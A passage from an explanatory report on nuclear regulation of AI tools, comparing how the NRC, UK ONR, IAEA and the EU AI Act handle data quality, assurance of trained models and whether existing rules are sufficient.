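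The study also found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The largest group deals with periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. Many of these guides assume that a person does the work. Others give too little help in judging calculations made with AI.

On a page updated in November 2026, the NRC uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. It applies the term to ordinary tools, such as software that classifies event reports. The NRC announces no new duties for plants on the page and still refers readers to the 2024 paper.

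UK law sets goals and mostly leaves the method to the operator. The operator must show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says this demonstration should compare AI with the alternatives. The operator remains legally accountable even if it buys the tool from a vendor, so it needs access to evidence about the training data, which the vendor may want to keep confidential.

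ONR's 2026 sandbox report is not a formal regulatory position. The 2024 paper, which Canada's regulator signed, is not binding either. Approval in one of the three countries does not guarantee approval in another.

**International guidance.** The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is part of a series on good practices and technical advances. As of April 2026, the agency was preparing a document on the safety and security implications of nuclear AI.

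The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty on data quality. Article 10 requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but does not name nuclear plants. A monitor that helps protect an emergency cooling pump could plausibly qualify. A document assistant or a deferral tool for drain pumps probably would not, although that depends on what a failure could cause. The Act also exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions.

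The duties for these listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027. An amendment delayed them from August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

### Are the existing nuclear rules enough?

ONR argues that regulators can apply goal-setting law to AI without waiting for detailed new rules, and that its latest sandbox confirmed this. After reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides, the NRC also describes its framework as "generally sufficient", though it sees areas that need clarification. The Southwest Research Institute's study lends some support, because most NRC requirements specify that a task must be completed, but not that a human must do it.

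The case for new guidance concerns how to judge the evidence. In 2024, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that standards for nuclear AI did not give enough assurance where failure would have serious consequences. They thought agreed standards were unlikely to arrive soon.

Adelard explains why the UK's two-part approach to safety software is hard to apply to trained models. Developers must show that they followed good practice at every stage, and independent assessors must examine the result. For conventional software, both can trace a requirement through the design to the finished code. They cannot do this for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from the data. Good development practice therefore gives less assurance that the model is free of errors.

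The sandbox is fairly weak evidence that the UK rules are sufficient. It lasted seven months and covered only single-task image-analysis systems that did not learn in service. Its stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI. ONR found no fundamental conflict with existing rules, but said that whether each system could meet them would depend on its detailed design.

Existing rules seem adequate for holding a plant responsible and for letting it propose an AI tool. They give much less guidance on how much evidence of data quality is enough. This gap may not matter much for the drain-pump tool, since a regulator can assess the three-month limit by conventional means. It matters more when a tool influences safety equipment and nobody has time to check its advice.
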